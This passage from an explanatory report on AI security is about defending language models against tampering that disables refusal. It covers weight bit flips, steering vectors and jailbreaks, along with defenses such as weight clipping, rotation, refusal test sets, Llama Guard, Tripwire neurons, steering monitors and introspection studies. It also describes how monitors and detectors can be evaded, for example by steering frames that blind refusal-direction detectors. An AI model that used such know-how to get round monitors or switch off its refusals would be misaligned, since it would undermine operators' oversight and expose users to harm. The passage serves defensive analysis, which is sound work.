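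Weights have a much narrower range, so clipping them is more effective. In the earlier example, a flip turned a weight of 0.156 into 10,240. If the layer's weights originally ran from −1 to 1, clipping would reduce this one to 1, which is still wrong but no longer large enough to outweigh everything else in the sum. With weight clipping, the average attack success rate fell to almost exactly that of the undamaged models (9.4%).

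Limiting values to a plausible range for each layer is weak protection against an attacker who expects it, because a wrong value can still fall within that range. A hash check detects any difference from the original.

Clipping weights to their original range leaves an intact model unchanged, because all its weights are already within that range. Clipping requires reading all the weights before each answer, which should take about as much memory traffic as generating one extra token. It has no effect on steering.

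A prompt-based defense showed the same pattern. Asking the model to consider the user's intention before answering cut the average attack success rate from 88.9% to 7.8%, but the rate was 88.7% when the attacker had prepared for the extra instructions. Results against an attacker who doesn't know about a defense are therefore a poor guide to the defense's strength.

*Rotated Robustness* limits the damage from a flip in a different way. A faulty weight does more damage the larger the activation it multiplies. In OPT-125M, the flips that caused a collapse affected weights attached to one activation of about 6, while its neighbors mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The defense mixes the activations $X$ with a rotation $Q$ and applies the reverse rotation to the weights $W$. Since $QQ^{\top}$ leaves everything unchanged, the result is the same:

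$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$

An activation of 6 spread evenly over that model's width of 768 entries contributes only $6/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.22, to each, so no single weight multiplies an extreme value. In 1,000 trials with random flips, none of the tested models collapsed. The defense slows prompt processing by 5% to 14% and token generation by 0.5% to 10%. The tests measured general damage to language ability, so they don't show whether chosen flips could still disable refusal in a rotated model.

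### How many test prompts are enough

A numerical check may miss a change that matters, so operators can also test refusal directly by regularly sending the model harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. This can reveal any kind of change that affects the model's answers to those requests.

The difficulty is random variation. Suppose, with invented rates, that an intact model gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests and that a fault raises this to 3%. The operator sounds an alarm when the count reaches a threshold, set so that an intact model triggers it in at most about 2% of tests. If the answers are independent, the binomial formula gives these results:

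| Test prompts | Expected harmful answers, intact | Expected harmful answers, faulty | Alarm at | False alarms | Faults noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.8% | 35% |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1.1% | 68% |
| 600 | 6 | 18 | 13 | 0.8% | 91% |

A test with 100 prompts would miss this fault about two-thirds of the time. A test with 600 would usually detect it, but would produce about three false alarms a year if the operator ran it daily, or about 74 if hourly. Ten prompts would be enough if the rate rose from 1% to 80%, as it does in many of the attacks described earlier.

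An imperfect judge makes small changes harder to detect. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the reported rates become about 3% and 5%, and the operator needs roughly twice as many prompts. The operator can use fewer prompts by turning off random sampling, reusing the same prompts, and checking for any changed answer, provided the hardware gives repeatable results.

Korznikov and colleagues found that different steering vectors can break refusal on different requests, so the choice of test prompts matters as much as the number. Test prompts also won't reveal a change that applies only to certain customers or only after a trigger phrase.

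### Classifiers and harm-detecting neurons

A classifier outside the model examines real requests or answers, so it doesn't depend on a test set. In the XSTest comparison by Kazemi and colleagues, the classifier Llama Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the harm-detecting neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. But the reported figures imply that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless requests, compared with about 14% for the neuron.

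Those false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a 4% rate means about 40 false alarms for each harmful request. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because XSTest's harmless requests are designed to look dangerous. Llama Guard also requires keeping another eight billion weights in memory, whereas reading the neuron's value takes almost no extra computation. But because Llama Guard is a separate model, tampering with the main model can't change its readings.

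*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses many harm-detecting neurons together. (This is not the Zhao group that separated harm from refusal.) The method selects neurons that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and excludes those that also respond strongly to ordinary exam questions. A simple classifier uses the activations of about 2,500 of the remaining neurons. If it classifies a request as harmful, the software holds those neurons at their average value for harmful requests while the model writes its answer, which triggers the model's own refusal.

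The average success rate of four prompt-based jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 1.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 24.1% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. The four models tested refused 2.5% to 3.8% of ordinary questions, up from none, and generation took up to 15% longer. Holding the neurons at those values all the time requires no classifier and adds no generation time, but it led to refusals of 12.5% to 31.3% of ordinary questions.

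The attacks in these tests changed only the prompt, so it isn't known how well Tripwire works in a damaged model. In the bit-flipped Vicuna model, the refusal direction stayed active while refusal failed, so a detector reading a similar signal might still recognize harmful requests. But holding neurons at the values they take on harmful requests wouldn't help if the flips had damaged whatever turns that signal into a refusal. In that case, it would be safer for the software to block the answer directly. The detector would also fail if someone overrode the neurons it reads.

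Steering can also make an internal detector fail. *SteeringFrames* (2026) describes small changes to the input, called frames, that steer a model that reads both images and text. Normally, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. With a frame that made the model more compliant, the AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### Noticing steering

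A monitor can detect steering directly, rather than through its effects. In the same experiments, a monitor that measured activity along the direction used for steering detected 91% to 100% of steered prompts, with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. Monitors using random directions typically detected 6% to 49%. Operators therefore need a good idea of which direction to watch, although monitors built for related directions often worked as well.

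*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tested a trained monitor that reads the activations of Qwen3-14B. The researchers added a fixed random vector to the activations with a positive or negative sign, and the monitor learned to identify the sign. The text gave no clue, so the monitor must have used the activations. But distinguishing two versions of a known vector is much easier than detecting an unknown vector.

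Some models can report a change to their activations when asked. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors representing concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

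Such answers might not depend on detection at all. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that adding a vector can make a model more likely to answer yes to questions in general, which fully explained the model's apparent success at answering whether an injection had occurred. But this tendency can't explain every result, because it wouldn't help a model identify where a vector was injected. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues asked models which of ten positions in the text contained an injected vector, and the models could sometimes answer correctly.

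Detection also depends heavily on how researchers prompt the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) first showed a Qwen model with 32 billion weights a document arguing that such introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Refusal training seems to suppress models' reports that vectors have been injected into their activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injected vectors with no false alarms. Removing its refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse. An operator could hardly use this method to detect tampering, since it removes the refusal behavior that detection is supposed to protect.

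Training a model specifically to detect steering works better but has drawbacks. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, and the weakest detected 43.3%. None raised a false alarm on unmodified inputs.

The trained models recognized vectors similar to those used in training, not disturbances in general. Gemma-2-9B detected vectors at a high rate if they pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but almost never detected those built by some other methods. The researchers had also trained the models to ignore random vectors, although Korznikov and colleagues found that these can break refusal.

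Detecting a steering vector didn't help the models resist it. In all five models tested, detection training raised the success rate of steering toward a wrong answer to a factual question by 4 to 25 percentage points. The training also weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-32B, which complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Rivera and Africa recovered some of Gemma's lost ability by scaling back the weight changes slightly, and detection remained high. Even so, an operator worried about unauthorized steering would probably do better to verify the software that runs the model than to train the model to detect steering.
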